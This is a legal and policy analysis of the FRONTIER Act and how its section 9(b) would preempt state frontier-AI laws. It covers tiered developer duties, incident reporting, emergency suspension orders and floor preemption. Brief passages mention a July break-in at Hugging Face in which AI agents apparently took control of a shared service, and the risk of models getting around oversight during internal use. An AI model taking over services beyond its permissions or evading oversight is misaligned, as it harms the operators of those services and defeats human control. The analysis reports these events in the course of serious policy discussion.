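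The FTC's wording is partly a truism, because any state law gives way to a federal statute it conflicts with. The dispute is whether a conflict exists, and an agency cannot settle that with a policy statement. The Food and Drug Administration had declared that its drug-label rules overrode certain state lawsuits, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and let a patient's suit stand. A final FTC statement could still discourage a cautious legislature from passing a law it would have to defend.

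### The June draft

In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, up from $15 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office.

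Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text did not distinguish federalizing the laws from preempting them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concludes that the language could preempt all three.

Brad Carson, who runs the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called overriding the states a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said it could not be the basis for productive dialogue, as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence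 Act of 2026* reports. The White House was a potential obstacle for the opposite reason, because it was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

LawAI, which studies AI law, thought Congress should not pass the draft as written. But it considered a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step".

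### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill has three levels of duties, each adding to the one before (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
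| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, register, and send risk summaries every three months |
| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

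The bill is stronger than the state laws in several ways. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which developers now largely decide for themselves. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued. The $600 million developer that gained $5 million by skipping a month of promised tests could be fined up to $30 million.

The bill would also have covered the July break-in. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, and one of those is loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July at the latest. The deadline would have been 8 July if finding agents in control of a shared service counted as loss of control, which the bill does not define.

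Finally, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days, which the Secretary could renew. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

The bill has weaknesses too. The licensed organisations would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $100 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage could pass, because the expected damage is $50 billion. Many people would refuse that bet. The new official could also raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them, even if smaller models turned out to be dangerous.

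For agents, the FRONTIER Act's most serious weakness may be that its list of topics for developers' frameworks omits how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. The three state laws require large developers to describe this, and the June draft included it. Under the Act, developers would still have to send the government summaries of internal-use risk, and the new official could add the topic back by regulation.

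After the break-in, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia asked for language on containing models in the FRONTIER Act and for a committee session in September to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Rep. Lori Trahan and a colleague pressed House leaders on AI that month, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

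### What section 9(b) would do to the frontier laws

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as Section 9(b)'s targets.

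| Duty in state law | Could states still impose it? | Is there a federal version? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Follow the framework | Arguable, since 9(b) mentions disclosure rather than conduct | Yes, for large developers |
| Report on each new model | No | Yes |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes, with a broader definition |
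| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois) | No | Yes, for large developers |
| File a disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | Arguable | Yes, for large developers |
| Protect whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | Probably | No |

The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers laws that states have already passed. The sponsors clearly mean it to, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the laws in the bill.

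Section 9(b) would also protect developers that the matching federal duties don't cover. Suppose the $600 million developer spent $900 million on AI over three years. The three state laws treat it as large, but the federal bill would not, because the developer spent less than $1 billion. The developer would have no federal duty to publish a framework, and states could no longer require one.

The bill would also leave a gap between the end of state duties and the start of the federal ones replacing them. It sets no delay for section 9, so that section would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. If that happened on 1 March 2027, states would immediately lose the power to require frameworks, but the federal requirement would not begin until 1 March 2028. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August 2027 to set up its system for receiving incident reports. Congress could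 close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

Most other state AI law would survive. The bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, protections for children, and rules for state governments' purchases. California's case against OpenAI could continue under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, though any part based on SB 53's reporting or disclosure rules would be at risk of preemption. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue under the federal act, except while the U.S. attorney general was already suing over the same violation.

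Oddly, Section 9(b) would bar California's planned expansion of incident reporting, but its wording does not cover a state ban on releasing dangerous models. Developers would probably argue that such a ban conflicts with the Secretary's power to issue emergency orders, and a court might agree.

### One national rule, or state laws as well?

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of rules. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate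 depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The frontier laws apply to so few companies that overriding them could produce only a small part of any such gain.

A better argument for a national rule is that a catastrophe would not stay within one state, and only the federal government has the intelligence agencies, classified information and national reach to deal with some of the dangers. It also seems unfair for California's voters to set the rules for a developer in Texas whose customers live everywhere. But Congress could create a strong federal regulator and still let states do more, and it could later override any state rule that caused real trouble.

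The best argument for state laws is that they already exist. If the Senate had kept the moratorium in July 2025, California could not have enforced the law Newsom signed that September, and there would still have been no federal law in its place. States can also try different approaches, and Congress can copy the ones that work. CSIS found that the more modest state approaches, which mirror what companies already do, became law and could serve as a model for federal law. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit provision, for example, closely follows Illinois's text.

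Supporters of a national rule can reply that the states have not done especially well. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July break-in, and no state frontier law can halt a dangerous model. Both points are true, but they support adding federal powers more than removing state ones. A federal regulator can also lose its budget or its interest in enforcement after an election, which would leave state laws as the only ones enforced.

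Some positions shifted after July. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism" in June, under which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. In August, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. The two requests are compatible, since a stronger state law would give Congress a stronger model to copy. But the second showed that OpenAI was willing to work with a state in the meantime. Anthropic went further in October, telling Newsom that courts should be able to block dangerous AI programs.

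The narrower bill also won over some sceptics. Nat Purser, who had concerns about the June draft, praised the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", and the consumer group Public Knowledge supports it, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objects to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public, including staff, report a critical safety incident in confidence, but it would not protect staff from retaliation.

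CCIA has kept opposing state bills one at a time. It asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

### Floor preemption and the new Congress

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would turn section 9(b) into floor preemption, which would let state laws more protective than the federal act survive. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, so it was unclear who would decide which laws were more protective, or how.

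The answer matters because a state law can be stronger than the bill in one respect and weaker in another. If a court compared individual duties, the bill's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline. California's whistleblower protections would stay, because the bill has none. California could also keep requiring a framework from the developer that spent only $900 million, even though the bill as introduced would have exempted that developer. But if the court compared whole laws, it might decide that SB 53 was weaker overall and set most of it aside.

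Federal medical privacy law, for example, sets a minimum and lets "more stringent" state rules stand. The federal health department has defined that phrase in a regulation that compares individual provisions. A state rule counts as more stringent if, for instance, it gives patients more access to their own records. A federal AI law could do the same, though some comparisons would be harder. A state that made incident reports public would inform more people, but a developer could argue that publicity helped attackers and made everyone less safe.

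Under a federal floor, states could still add stricter rules, so CCIA would not get the single set of rules it wants. Developers would get some relief, because a federal framework or audit could satisfy several states at once if their requirements were similar.

The midterm elections made a federal law that sets minimum rules more likely than one that limits what states can require. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Smith in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (7 December 2026). Smith expects state rules to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so Trahan and Obernolte would have to reintroduce theirs. Until then, Republican leaders could still try to attach preemption to a year-end bill, as they did in 2025.

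Even if Democrats controlled both chambers, they could not pass a federal floor on their own. A floor would set a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws standing. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, could veto such a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats can also block the kind of preemption Trump prefers, and if neither side gives way, the state laws stay in force.
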